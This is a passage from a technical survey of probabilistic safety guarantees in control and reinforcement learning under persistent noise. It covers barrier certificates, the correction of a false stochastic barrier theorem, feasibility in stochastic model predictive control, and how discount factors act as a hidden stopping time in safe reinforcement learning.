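Here m is the number of free coefficients in the optimisation, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample is misleading. With confidence at least 1 − δ, a new shock increases h with probability at least 1 − ε from any state in the certified region. The system reaches S safely with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ and stays there forever. With 16 coefficients, ε = 3% and δ = 0.1%, the formula requires 1,528 samples.

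In one example, the state is a point in the plane and the safe set is the disc of radius 1. Each step halves the state and adds the old state multiplied by d(0.4 + r²), where r is the old distance from the centre and d is a random number between −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The largest robust invariant set is a disc that covers 10% of the safe set, and a method that requires h to grow for every possible shock can't certify anything beyond it. The sample-based method certifies 87% of the safe set. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is 97% for starts one step from S, 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. From the point (0.45, 0), the guarantee is 94% for all time. An earlier method for finite horizons guarantees only 0.97ᴺ for N steps, which is below 5% at 100 steps.

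The set S need not be the largest possible. For a model of two interacting species, Wu and colleagues certified 94% of the safe set with an invariant set that covers 66% of it, and 89% with one that covers 12%.

Whether S is invariant depends on the assumed range of the noise. In the disc example, a shock of 2 would push a state at the edge of S out of it. Samples of noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 would not indicate whether such shocks can occur.

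### Exact certificates for a finite horizon

Exact certificates are possible over a finite horizon even when the noise never vanishes. In *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, Xue (2026) considers continuous-time systems with a bounded safe set whose boundary is smooth, and requires the noise to act in every direction with at least some fixed strength.

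The certificate v(x, t) now depends on the state x and the time remaining t. It must be at least 1 on the edge of the safe set at all times and at least 0 everywhere when no time remains. Inside the safe set, v must not rise on average as the system runs and t shrinks, which means the rate at which v grows with t must be at least the average rate at which the system's motion raises it.

This requirement makes v a supermartingale again. If the certificate's value is at most ε at the start, when the whole horizon T remains, it proves that the probability of leaving by time T is at most ε.

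Xue proves the converse with a strict margin. If the true probability is below ε from every permitted start, a polynomial certificate exists. When the dynamics and the sets are also polynomial, a program that keeps raising the degree will eventually find one, though nobody knows in advance which degree is enough.

His simplest example is Brownian motion between limits at ±1, starting within 0.1 of the centre, over one unit of time. The exact exit probability is at most 63.4%. Polynomials of degree 4 certify an upper bound of 80%, degree 8 certifies 70%, and degree 16 certifies 66%. No degree can certify 63%, because the exact probability is higher than that for some starting points.

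Every further unit of time multiplies the survival probability by about 0.29. A system that starts at the centre has a 99.7% probability of exiting by time 5, so no valid certificate can give an upper bound below that. Xue's assumption that the noise has at least a fixed strength everywhere also rules out an absorbing subset, so every system his theorem covers is certain to leave its safe set eventually.

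### The condition that decides

For a compact safe set and a continuous rule that does not change with time, permanent safety is possible from some state exactly when the safe set contains an absorbing subset. Unbounded additive noise is the standard reason why it does not. Tkachev and Abate work this out for systems of the form

x(k+1) = α + μx(k) + (β + σx(k))w(k),

where w(k) is standard Gaussian. If σ is 0 and β is not, the next state can be anywhere on the line, whatever α and μ are, so no bounded set can be absorbing. The running example is the case with α = 0, μ = 0.5 and β = 1.

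A system can have no absorbing subset even when its noise is bounded, as with the coin-tossing walk and the running example with its noise cut off at 3. Unbounded noise also does not rule out an absorbing subset. In the formula above, if σ is not 0, the noise vanishes at −β/σ, and that point is absorbing if the rest of the rule also leaves the state there.

Finding out which case applies can be hard. There is no absorbing subset if the noise can eventually carry the state from anywhere into some unsafe region of positive size, but for a complicated system this condition may be harder to check than whether an absorbing subset exists. Computing the sets Aₙ gives the answer if one of them is empty or two successive ones are equal, but this may not happen in any finite number of steps. Tkachev and Abate know of no general automatic procedure that computes absorbing sets exactly.

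## Claims of probability-one safety in control and their correction (2019–2026)

A false theorem published in 2020 seemed to contradict the result of the last section. According to the theorem, quite modest controllers can keep a system in a bounded safe set forever with probability one, despite unending Gaussian noise. A companion theorem in the same paper is true, but only for a controller that can apply unlimited control input and react without delay.

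### Barrier functions that choose the action

The certificates in the last section are used to check an existing controller, while a control barrier function helps choose the action. Engineers describe the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For example, if x must stay between −5 and 5, they can use h(x) = 25 − x². At each moment, a small program called the safety filter looks for the action that meets a condition on h and is closest to the one requested by the driver or main controller.

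Two such conditions work when there is no noise. The zeroing form limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −h.

Then h(t) is at least h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero, so the state can approach the edge only more and more slowly, without reaching it. The reciprocal form uses a function such as B = 1/h, which goes to infinity at the edge, and limits how fast B may grow. As long as B is finite, the state has not reached the edge.

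Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended both forms to continuous-time systems with Gaussian noise. He replaced the rates of change with average rates, which include the effect of noise on the average of a curved function. His theorems state that a system starting in the safe set stays there forever with probability one if the controller meets either condition at all times. A 2019 conference paper already contained the reciprocal form. The zeroing form was new, and engineers preferred it because it doesn't call for extreme actions near the edge of the safe set. *Automatica* published Clark's paper in 2021, and So and colleagues list five later papers that relied on the zeroing guarantee, on subjects from networks of cooperating machines to robots whose position is uncertain.

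A continuous version of the running example contradicts the theorem. Let the state follow dx = −0.69x dt + dW, so that without noise it would halve in each unit of time. The average rate of change of 25 − x² is 1.39x² − 1, and the zeroing condition requires it to be at least x² − 25, which is true for every x. The theorem would therefore imply that the state never leaves the interval from −5 to 5, even without a safety filter. In fact it leaves after about 10.6 million units of time on average.

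### The counterexample

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that the zeroing theorem contradicted a 2021 result by other researchers that the exit time is finite with positive probability. In their example, a state has to stay above a limit while a preset command pushes it down at speed 1. A safety filter that changes the command as little as the zeroing condition allows lets the state sink to the limit, which becomes its resting point. With noise of strength 1, the state spends about 49% of its time on the unsafe side, although the condition holds at every safe state.

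The refutation by So and colleagues, including Clark himself, uses an even simpler system, Brownian motion with no controller and no drift. The safe states are x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, so the condition is 0 ≥ −x, which every positive x satisfies. But Brownian motion that starts at 0 goes negative at once. If it starts at 1, it falls below zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, and within a hundred units with probability 92%.

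Clark's proof fails in an induction over the successive times when h crosses some low level θ. While h is below θ, the proof compares it with a simpler process that never exceeds h and whose fall is easy to bound. It extends this comparison from each crossing to the next, which covers all future time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period immediately afterward, however short. All the crossing times after the start therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

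Clark had used the same induction for the reciprocal form. So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample to the theorem, but they proved the theorem another way. Near the edge, the reciprocal condition keeps the average growth rate of B below a constant. The probability that B exceeds a level K within a given time therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so the probability that B becomes infinite is zero. *Automatica* published a comment by So and Fan in 2025, four years after the original paper.

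The 2020 paper contains another guarantee that cannot hold as stated, for systems whose state the controller must estimate from noisy measurements. Clark assumes that, with any desired probability below one, the estimation error stays below some fixed bound for all time. But persistent Gaussian noise also drives the error. In a linear system, the error is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck-type process, so it eventually exceeds every fixed bound. The guarantee is sound over a finite horizon, with a bound that depends on the horizon's length.

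### How hard the controller has to push

The reciprocal theorem is a real exception to the rule that persistent Gaussian noise always wins in a bounded set. To see what it costs, let h be the distance to a single limit and let it follow

dh = (g σ²/h) dt + σ dW,

where σ is the strength of the noise. The controller pushes the state away from the limit, harder the closer it gets, and g measures the push relative to the noise. So and colleagues prove that the state never touches the limit if g is at least ½.

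The threshold is at g = ½ because the quantity h^(1−2g) behaves like a fair game. It has no drift, since the effects of the push and the curvature of the power cancel. If g is above ½, the exponent is negative and the quantity is infinite at the limit. By Ville's inequality, a fair game that starts at a finite value has probability zero of reaching infinity, so the state has probability zero of touching the limit. If g is below ½, the quantity is zero at the limit, and a state starting at distance h reaches distance R before touching the limit with probability (h/R)^(1−2g). This probability tends to zero as R grows, so the state is certain to touch the limit.

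At g = ½ exactly, log h takes the place of the power. The probability of coming within a distance a of the limit before getting as far away as R is then

log(R/h) / log(R/a).

For fixed R this probability tends to 0 as a shrinks, so the state never touches the limit. For fixed a it tends to 1 as R grows, so the state is certain to come within a of the limit, however small a is. The lemma by So and colleagues states that the smallest distance reached is positive in this case too, but the calculation in their appendix contradicts this. The appendix also contradicts the lemma for pushes that grow faster than 1/h near the limit, because such pushes are weaker than 1/h far from the limit and let the state return again and again.

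The distance of a Brownian motion from a fixed point follows the equation with g = ½ in the plane, where the motion is recurrent, and with g = 1 in three-dimensional space, where it is transient.

The table gives the results for noise of strength 1 and a state that starts at distance 1 from the only limit.

| Push at distance h | Probability of ever touching the limit | Probability of ever coming within 0.01 |
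|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 1/(4h) | 100% | 100% |
| 1/(2h) | 0 | 100% |
| 1/h | 0 | 1% |
| 1/√h | 9% | 10% |

The last row shows that a push that becomes infinite at the limit may not be enough. It has to grow at least as fast as 1/h, with a large enough constant. The corrected zeroing condition of So and colleagues, derived from B = 1/h, amounts to g = 1 near the limit, which is twice the push needed. With B = 1/h^q for a small positive q, the same derivation gives g = (1 + q)/2, which approaches the minimum of ½ as q shrinks.

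With limits on both sides, a suitable push keeps the state inside forever. For limits at ±5 and noise of strength 1, one choice is

(π/10) tan(π|x|/10)

towards the centre, which is close to 1/h near either limit. This is how Brownian motion behaves if one looks only at the paths that never leave the interval. The push is about 1 at a state of 4, 10 at 4.9 and 100 at 4.99. Because the state can't escape to infinity, it comes arbitrarily close to both limits again and again, so the controller needs more force than any given maximum infinitely often.

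A real motor has a maximum force, so the system is certain to exit eventually. If the force is at most F, the controller does best to push towards the centre at full strength all the time. Starting from the centre, the mean exit time is then finite for every F. It is about 11,000 units of time for F = 1 and about 61 million for F = 2.

Real controllers also act at intervals. If the controller above updated its push ten times per unit of time and held it constant in between, then at 4.99 it would apply a push of 100 for a tenth of a unit. That would carry the state to −5.01, past the opposite limit, even without noise. Resetting the state to 0 at each update works better, but the noise that arrives between two resets is then an ordinary Gaussian shock, and the fixed-hazard argument applies. The hazard falls very quickly as the intervals shrink. In the running example, resetting once per step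 leaves a hazard of 5.7 in ten million. With ten resets per step, the noise between resets has a tenth of the variance, and the probability of being outside at one of the ten checks is about 3 in 10⁵⁵. This probability reaches zero only in the limit of continuous control, so a theorem about continuous time does not guarantee that a digital controller will stay safe forever.

### Bounds for a fixed number of steps

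Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the problem by working in discrete time, on the grounds that continuous-time methods in effect assume a controller with infinite bandwidth. They bound the probability of an exit within K steps. Suppose that h never exceeds M and that its expected next value is always at least αh + δ, with α between 0 and 1 and δ between 0 and M(1 − α). Then

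P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x(0))/M) × ((αM + δ)/M)ᴷ.

In the running example with h = 25 − x², the expected next value is 0.25h + 17.75, so the bound on the probability of exit within K steps from the state 0 is 1 − 0.96ᴷ. The bound is 34% for ten steps and 98% for a hundred, while the true probability of exit within a hundred steps is about 0.15%. The bound is so loose because it depends only on the average of h, not on how rarely h falls far below that average.

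A safety filter that ignores the noise can fail to meet even the condition on the average of h. Inserting the expected next state into h gives 25 − x²/4, but the average of h over the actual next states is lower by 1, the variance of the shock. Cosner and colleagues correct for this by tightening the filter's condition slightly. They tested the correction in a detailed simulation of a four-legged robot that had to walk along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. Over 50 runs per controller, the robot left the path less often and by smaller distances with the corrected filter than with the plain one.

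Their 2024 paper replaces Ville's inequality with one that David Freedman proved, which also uses the variance. Suppose that h does not fall on average, starts at λ, and never drops more than 1 below its expected value in a single step. If the variance of each step is at most s² and V = s²K, Cosner and colleagues obtain

P(exit within K steps) ≤ (V/(λ + V))^(λ+V) × e^λ.

For K = 100 steps, a ceiling of 10 on h and a start at λ = 5, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of failure at 50% whatever the variance. Freedman's inequality gives 0.3% if the standard deviation per step is 0.1, 10% if it is 0.2, and 63% if it is 0.5, so it is the better choice only when the noise is fairly weak. Its restriction to drops of at most 1 also excludes Gaussian noise unless the tail is cut off. Over a long enough horizon, both bounds reach 100% or come arbitrarily close to it.

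Worst-case analysis is the usual alternative for bounded noise, but it can be far too pessimistic. In one of the 2024 examples, the system keeps 99% of its state at each step and adds a shock between −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of at most a third. Because the shocks could all be −1 for a long time, the analysis guarantees only that the state stays above −100, although the state's long-run standard deviation is at most 2.4.

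The same paper applies Freedman's inequality to a simplified model of a two-legged robot that takes three steps per second and has to walk around a circular obstacle. Here h, the distance to the obstacle, has no upper limit, so the older bound does not apply. Cosner and colleagues varied the maximum size of the random pushes and the caution of the filter, and compared their bound with failure rates from 5,000 simulated trials. They also marked the earliest moment when the worst possible pushes could cause a collision. After that moment a worst-case analysis can no longer guarantee safety, whereas the probability bound rises gradually with the size of the pushes.

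*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, from October 2025, returns to a guarantee for each step. The filter must choose an action for which h keeps at least a fraction α of its value with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper gives four ways to check this condition: one uses the mean of the next h and an upper limit on it, another uses the mean and variance, and two use recorded shocks. In simulations of a four-legged robot in a corridor, δ was 10% and the horizon was 20 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run was only 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The robot stayed safe far more often than that with all four methods.

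The four versions differ in how much noise they tolerate. If the noise is too strong, no action meets the condition, so the filter cannot return one. This happened once the standard deviation of the sideways shock reached 0.03 for the version that uses only the mean, 0.16 for the version that uses the mean and variance, and 0.21 for the best version, which uses recorded shocks directly. The best version took about 80 milliseconds to compute an action, compared with less than 4 for each of the others.

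The researchers also sent a real robot at 1 metre per second across a 3-metre ramp that sloped sideways and had slippery plates on it. The robot consistently left the permitted strip without a filter and with a filter that ignored the noise. With a filter based on 5,000 recorded steps on the same course, it stayed inside in four runs out of five. With so few runs, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

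### When the planner has no plan

Model predictive control can be left without a permitted plan, just as a filter can be left without a permitted action. At every step, the controller plans its actions for the next N steps so that the predicted states respect the limits, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. Engineers want recursive feasibility, meaning that if a plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. They can ensure this under bounded noise by keeping a margin as large as the worst shock, but no margin is large enough for unbounded noise, so a shock will eventually leave the controller with no permitted plan.

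Suppose a controller can move the state by at most 1 per step, a standard Gaussian shock is then added, and the next state must lie within ±5 with probability at least 99%. The controller must aim for a point within about 2.67 of the centre, which it can do only if the current state is within 3.67. A state of 4.5 is still safe, but even the largest allowed move leaves a 6.7% risk of an exit at the next step.

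One remedy is a backup controller. Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024), in *Probabilistically Input-to-State Stable Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, switch to one whenever the planner finds no solution. They analyse linear systems that are stable without control, for which the backup may be zero input. They prove that, for any finite number of steps and any probability below one, the state stays with that probability within a bound that shrinks over time to a level set by the strength of the noise.

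Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, start each plan from the state distribution predicted one step earlier rather than from the measured state. A shock cannot change a prediction made before it arrived, so the rest of the old plan remains valid and the planner only has to add one step at the end. If the final target region is suitably designed, it can always add that step, so once a first plan exists, a plan exists at every later step, even under Gaussian noise.

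Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to such rules. They argue that a forecast at departure that the tyres would probably hold is no use to a driver who has a puncture. They also point out that these methods reject an infeasible state at the start of a run but accept the same state later. Their planner always starts from the measured state. If no plan meets the limits, it widens them by the smallest factor that makes one possible and penalises the widening. They prove that the need to widen the limits vanishes over time on average, although under persistent Gaussian noise a later shock can always bring it back.

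The two approaches differ in the example with the state at 4.5. Suppose the planner had predicted a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a shock of 3 then took the state to 4.5. Based on that prediction, doing nothing at the next step is acceptable because the risk of an exit is only 0.7%, but the actual risk is 31%. Knaup and Tsiotras reduce this problem by planning a feedback rule that corrects the action according to how far the measured state is from the prediction, but their limits still apply to the prediction. The planner of Fiacchini and colleagues would have to widen the limits to about ±5.8, and it would push back with full force. The risk of leaving the original limits would then be 6.7%, the lowest that any controller can achieve from that state.

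## Discount factors as a hidden stopping time in safe reinforcement learning (2019–2026)

Unlike the filters and planners of the last section, reinforcement learning doesn't need a model of the system, because the program improves its controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Most such programs give each step g times the weight of the step before, where the discount factor g is slightly below one. This amounts to assuming that the task ends at a random moment, after 1/(1 − g) steps on average. A limit on discounted failures therefore covers only failures before that moment, so a system that is certain to fail eventually can still satisfy it.

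### Learning under a constraint

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. The program receives a numerical reward r(t) at each step t and looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

r(0) + g r(1) + g² r(2) + …

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, and the expected discounted sum of the costs must stay below a limit. A common method subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward and trains the policy on the result. The program raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below. Engineers would otherwise have to guess the weight, and too large a weight can produce a policy that stays safe by never attempting the task. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove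 in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that, with the right weight, the weighted problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit and the program can choose among all policies. With a neural network as the policy, the two values are close if the network can approximate any policy well.

### An end that arrives at random

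Suppose a task ends after each step with probability 1 − g, regardless of what has happened so far. The task then reaches step t with probability gᵗ, so the reward at step t has weight gᵗ in the expected undiscounted total, the same weight it has in the discounted sum. The expected number of steps is 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

Lloyd Shapley used a random end of this kind in his 1953 paper on stochastic games, in which two players move between positions and every move has a positive probability of stopping the game, which keeps the expected winnings finite. Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar brought discounting to verification in *Discounting the Future in Systems Theory* (2003), on the grounds that a bug in the distant future of a system that never stops is less troubling than a bug today. Paternain and colleagues rederive the equivalence between discounting and random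 stopping for reinforcement learning. Their formula has an extra factor of 1 − g because they use the probability that the task ends at step t instead of the probability that it is still running. The factor is the same for every policy, so it does not change which policy is best.

For a system with safety limits, the discounted failure probability is the probability that the exit comes while the task is still running:

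g P(τ = 1) + g² P(τ = 2) + g³ P(τ = 3) + …

If the hazard rate is a constant p, then P(τ = k) is p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and the series adds up to

gp / (1 − g(1 − p)).

The table gives this probability for a hazard of 1 in 10,000 and for the running example started at 0.

| Discount factor | Mean number of steps | Hazard of 1 in 10,000 | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
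| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 50% | 13% |
| 1 (no discount) | infinite | 100% | 100% |

Both systems are certain to fail, yet with g = 0.99 both satisfy a requirement that the discounted failure probability be at most 1%.

A discount factor implies a random end, which differs from a fixed deadline at the same average time. Most tasks end before the mean, and about 1% last more than 4.6 times the mean. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, it has a 63% chance of failing within a fixed 10,000 steps, but a 50% chance of failing before a random end that comes after 10,000 steps on average.

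### First failures and unsafe steps

A discounted cost equals a failure probability only if the cost counts at most once per run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) consider systems that cannot leave the unsafe set after entering it, such as a robot that has fallen over. They average the probability of staying safe for h steps over all h, with weights (1 − g)gʰ, where g is the discount factor, and require this average to be at least 1 − δ. They show that this requirement is equivalent to an ordinary discounted constraint with a cost of 1 on entering the unsafe set and no cost afterwards.

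The equivalence holds up to a factor of g, which hardly matters when g is close to one. A failure at step t counts as a failure for every horizon h longer than t, and the weights of those horizons add up to gᵗ⁺¹. In the discounted sum, the same failure has weight gᵗ. Cordiano and colleagues used the same flag for the first unsafe step without any discount, and they needed systems that can stay safe forever for the constraint to be satisfiable.

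Wagener and colleagues' training method uses a backup policy that is fairly safe from the starting state. The backup takes over whenever the learning policy proposes an action riskier than the backup's by more than a set threshold. The learning program treats the takeover as the end of the run and subtracts one point. After training, the learned policy runs without the backup, and its discounted failure probability is at most that of the backup plus the remaining training error. In simulated robot tasks, the method caused far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods. The guarantee holds only up to the same random stopping time as the constraint, so it does not show how long a machine will last if it keeps running after that.

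Many other programs use a discounted count of unsafe steps, which can differ greatly from the probability of having any. The running example and the sluggish controller from the section on recurrence spend the same long-run share of steps outside the limits, and with g = 0.9999 the expected discounted count is about 0.15 for both. But the sluggish controller's unsafe steps come in clusters, so its probability of failing before the random end is about 2%, compared with 13% for the running example. If an unsafe state is permanent, each failure adds as much as 1/(1 − g) to the count, which is 10,000 here.

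A limit on the number of unsafe steps also limits the failure probability, since a run that fails has at least one unsafe step. A limit on the discounted share of unsafe steps is much weaker. With g = 0.99, the weights of all steps add up to 100 and no step weighs more than 1, so a policy that leaves the safe set for exactly one step in every run still meets a requirement that 99% of the total weight be safe.

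### From a discount factor to a guaranteed horizon

Paternain and colleagues choose the limit on the count so that it guarantees safety up to a given step T. Their theorem requires

expected discounted number of unsafe steps ≤ δgᵀ.

The probability of staying safe through step T is then at least 1 − δ. Every step up to T has a weight of at least gᵀ, so the undiscounted expected number of unsafe steps up to T is at most δgᵀ/gᵀ = δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of any unsafe step up to T is also at most δ.

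The discount factor has to suit the horizon. If each step is unsafe with the same probability q, the theorem requires

q ≤ δ(1 − g)gᵀ.

The right-hand side is largest when g = T/(T + 1), which makes the mean random end about T. Its maximum is about δ/(2.7T), so even with the best discount factor, q must be about 2.7 times smaller than Boole's inequality alone requires.

A badly matched discount factor can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. Suppose we want the running system to stay within its limits for 1,000 steps with 99% probability. The perfect controller, which resets the state to 0 before every shock, has only a 0.06% chance of failing in that time. With g = 0.999, the theorem allows an unsafe probability of 3.7 in a million per step, and the perfect controller meets this limit, with a probability of 0.57 in a million. With g = 0.99, the theorem allows only 4.3 in a billion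 for the same task, which no controller can achieve against this noise.

The theorem also shows that some policy satisfies the constraint if a policy exists that keeps the system safe *forever* with probability at least 1 − δgᵀ(1 − g). Under persistent unbounded noise, no such policy exists for a bounded safe set. But the guarantee up to step T does not depend on this condition. It holds for any policy that satisfies the limit on the count, and we can check that limit directly for the perfect controller with g = 0.999.

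*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) applies the same result to systems that engineers cannot restart after each trial, but its version misplaces a term and is false as printed. For δ = 1%, g = 0.99 and T = 100, the original theorem limits the discounted number of unsafe steps to 0.0037, while the 2021 formula allows up to 0.996. A policy that is certain to be unsafe at step 1, and only then, has a discounted number of 0.99 and would satisfy the 2021 formula.

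### What discounting makes possible

No policy keeps the running example safe forever with 99% probability, so a program given that requirement without a discount would raise the weight on the safety cost indefinitely. Discounting often lets many policies meet the requirement, and the program can then choose the one that performs best.

Discounting also makes the calculation reliable. As the section on verification explained, the equation for the probability of staying safe forever can have infinitely many solutions. The discounted failure probability f satisfies

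f(x) = g × expected value of f at the next state

for every safe x, with f equal to 1 at unsafe states. The factor g makes this a contraction, which means that each application of the equation brings any two guesses closer together by at least that factor. The equation therefore has only one bounded solution, and repeated application leads to it from any starting guess.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study noise-free systems in which a controller has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The undiscounted equation for this task is not a contraction, so the usual learning methods need not converge. Hsu and colleagues therefore introduce a discount factor g, which they interpret as the probability that the run continues after each step. They prove that every starting state that succeeds under the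 discounted equation also succeeds without the discount, and that the set of these states approaches the full set of successful starting states as g tends to 1.

They note that the discounted version of a pure safety task lacks this protection. Stopping at a random time makes the reach-avoid task harder, because a run that stops early has not reached its target, but it makes the safety task easier, because a run that stops before it hits anything counts as safe. Discounting therefore always makes the running example look safer than it is. Taking g closer to 1 does not recover a useful answer, since the discounted failure probability tends to 100%.

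De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar mention robustness as a further benefit of discounting. In the section on verification, a disturbance that occurs once in a billion steps reduced the probability of permanent safety from one to zero. With g = 0.999, the same disturbance raises the discounted failure probability only from zero to about one in a million. Software that approximates a system with a small error at each step can therefore give accurate discounted probabilities.

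Some tasks do end at unpredictable times. The discounted model fits a delivery robot whose trip has about the same chance of ending in every minute, if the engineer derives g from the average trip length. If trips have a known maximum length, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues turns a discounted limit into a guarantee for the whole trip.

### Late failures and the choice of step length

For a machine that keeps running, discounting gives late failures almost no weight. Suppose one policy has a 0.1% chance of failing at the first step and never fails afterwards, while another is certain to fail at step 1,000. With g = 0.99, the discounted failure probability is 0.099% for the first policy and 0.0043% for the second. A limit of 0.05% would therefore reject the first policy, which has a 99.9% chance of never failing, and accept the second, which always fails.

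The horizon in seconds also depends on how often the controller acts. With g = 0.99, the random stopping time averages 2 seconds at 50 actions per second and 1 second at 100. Doubling the control frequency without changing g therefore halves the average period over which failures count.

Engineers seldom choose the discount factor g with safety in mind, because it strongly affects how well a program learns. In the analysis of Paternain and colleagues, for example, the error from representing the policy with a neural network grows in proportion to 1/(1 − g). A value such as 0.99 keeps this error small but also sets the safety horizon to about 100 steps, whatever the machine's task.

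One remedy is to use a separate discount factor for costs, closer to 1 than the one for rewards. The cost horizon is still finite, but the engineer can base it on the machine's intended service life. Learning becomes harder because the program has to estimate how an action affects failures thousands of steps later.

### Maximising the survival factor

If a machine is certain to fail eventually but has no planned end of operation, one can instead look for the policy with the largest survival factor, the number by which the survival probability is multiplied at each step in the long run. The best policy under this factor can differ from the best one under a discount. Suppose policy A has a 0.1% chance of failing at every step, while policy B starts with a manoeuvre that fails 10% of the time and then has a 0.01% chance of failing at each step.

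| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted failure probability, g = 0.99 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Discounted failure probability, g = 0.999 | 50% | 18% |
| Probability of lasting 10,000 steps | 0.005% | 33% |
| Mean number of steps before failure | 1,000 | 9,001 |
| Survival factor | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

Policy A has the lower discounted failure probability when g is below about 0.992, and B does when g is above it. B always has the larger survival factor, but that factor would be the same even if B's first manoeuvre failed 99% of the time, because it does not depend on how the system starts. Maximising the survival factor is sensible only if early risk is similar for all policies or the engineer limits that risk separately.

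Champagnat and Claisse (2018), in *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions*, show that the two criteria are ends of one scale. They study populations that are certain to die out, with a controller that influences births and deaths, as conservationists might do for an endangered species. They let the discount factor exceed one, so that later steps count for *more*. With a reward of 1 for each safe step, the expected total is

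P(τ > 0) + g P(τ > 1) + g² P(τ > 2) + …

For large n, P(τ > n) is about Cρⁿ, where ρ is the survival factor and C depends on the starting state. The total is therefore finite as long as g is below 1/ρ. As g rises towards 1/ρ for the largest achievable ρ, the totals of the policies with this ρ grow without bound while those of all other policies stay finite, so the best policy must then have the largest survival factor.

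Champagnat and Claisse work in continuous time, where the extinction rate λ takes the place of −log ρ and the discount rate β that of log g. Let λ* be the lowest extinction rate that any policy achieves. As β approaches λ*, the best total is approximately

M / (λ* − β),

where M is the largest value, among the policies with rate λ*, of the average reward under the quasi-stationary distribution multiplied by the constant C for the starting state. The early risk thus matters again, but only for choosing between policies with equal survival factors. Their theorem for the opposite aim covers controllers that should drive a population to extinction, as a doctor does with a pathogen.

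*A variational characterization of the optimal exit rate for controlled diffusions* (Arapostathis and Borkar, 2020) describes the lowest rate at which a controlled system in continuous time can exit a bounded region. If the controller chooses from a bounded range of actions and Gaussian noise acts in every direction with at least a fixed strength, this rate is the same from every starting state in the region. It is an eigenvalue of an equation that includes the choice of the best action in each state. A policy that depends only on the current state achieves this rate, so remembering the past or changing the policy over time cannot reduce it.

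Arapostathis and Borkar also connect the exit rate with the Q-process, which describes the trajectories that never leave. For a diffusion, the Q-process follows the same equation as the original system with an extra push away from the edge. The exit rate equals

½ × average of (extra push / noise strength)²,

where the average is over the long-run distribution of the Q-process. For Brownian motion with noise of strength 1 between −5 and 5, the extra push is the force (π/10) tan(π|x|/10) from the last section, and the formula gives π²/200, or about 0.049 per unit of time. The survival probability therefore falls by about 5% per unit of time in the long run. The better a controller already contains the noise, the smaller the extra push that its surviving trajectories seem to receive.

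### An algorithm that learns the factor

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar made the survival factor a learning objective in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (November 2026). They object to limits on expected cumulative costs because such limits spread the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory, although a car can collide in a single step. Their systems have finitely many states, and two controllers act at every step. The regular controller tries to do the task at the lowest average cost. The emergency controller tries to maximise the survival factor, assuming the regular controller takes the worst possible actions.

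The survival factor is an average growth rate, so a program can learn it from experience. Let d be the probability, given the current state and actions, that the next state is safe. Lin and colleagues imagine a system that always moves to a safe state, with the probabilities of the safe moves scaled up to add to one. They multiply the values of d along each path of this system. The average product over all paths equals the real system's survival probability, so in the long run it shrinks by the survival factor at each step. Control theorists call this kind of objective risk-sensitive because an average of products responds strongly to rare bad paths.

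The learning program keeps a score for every combination of state, regular action and emergency action. After each step it adjusts the score of the combination it has just used:

- If the next state is unsafe, the score moves a little towards zero.
- If the next state is safe, the score moves towards the best worst-case score available there, divided by a fixed reference score.

The division keeps the scores from shrinking to zero, which makes a discount factor unnecessary. Lin and colleagues prove that the scores converge with probability one and that the reference score converges to the best worst-case survival factor. For this proof they assume, among other things, that the system can get from every safe state to every other under any policy and that the program keeps trying every combination.

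The regular controller learns more slowly. It minimises the average task cost of a system modified to resemble the Q-process, so states from which trajectories rarely survive have little influence on the average. The modification uses weights calculated as if each pair of actions were used forever, so it matches the true Q-process only in special cases.

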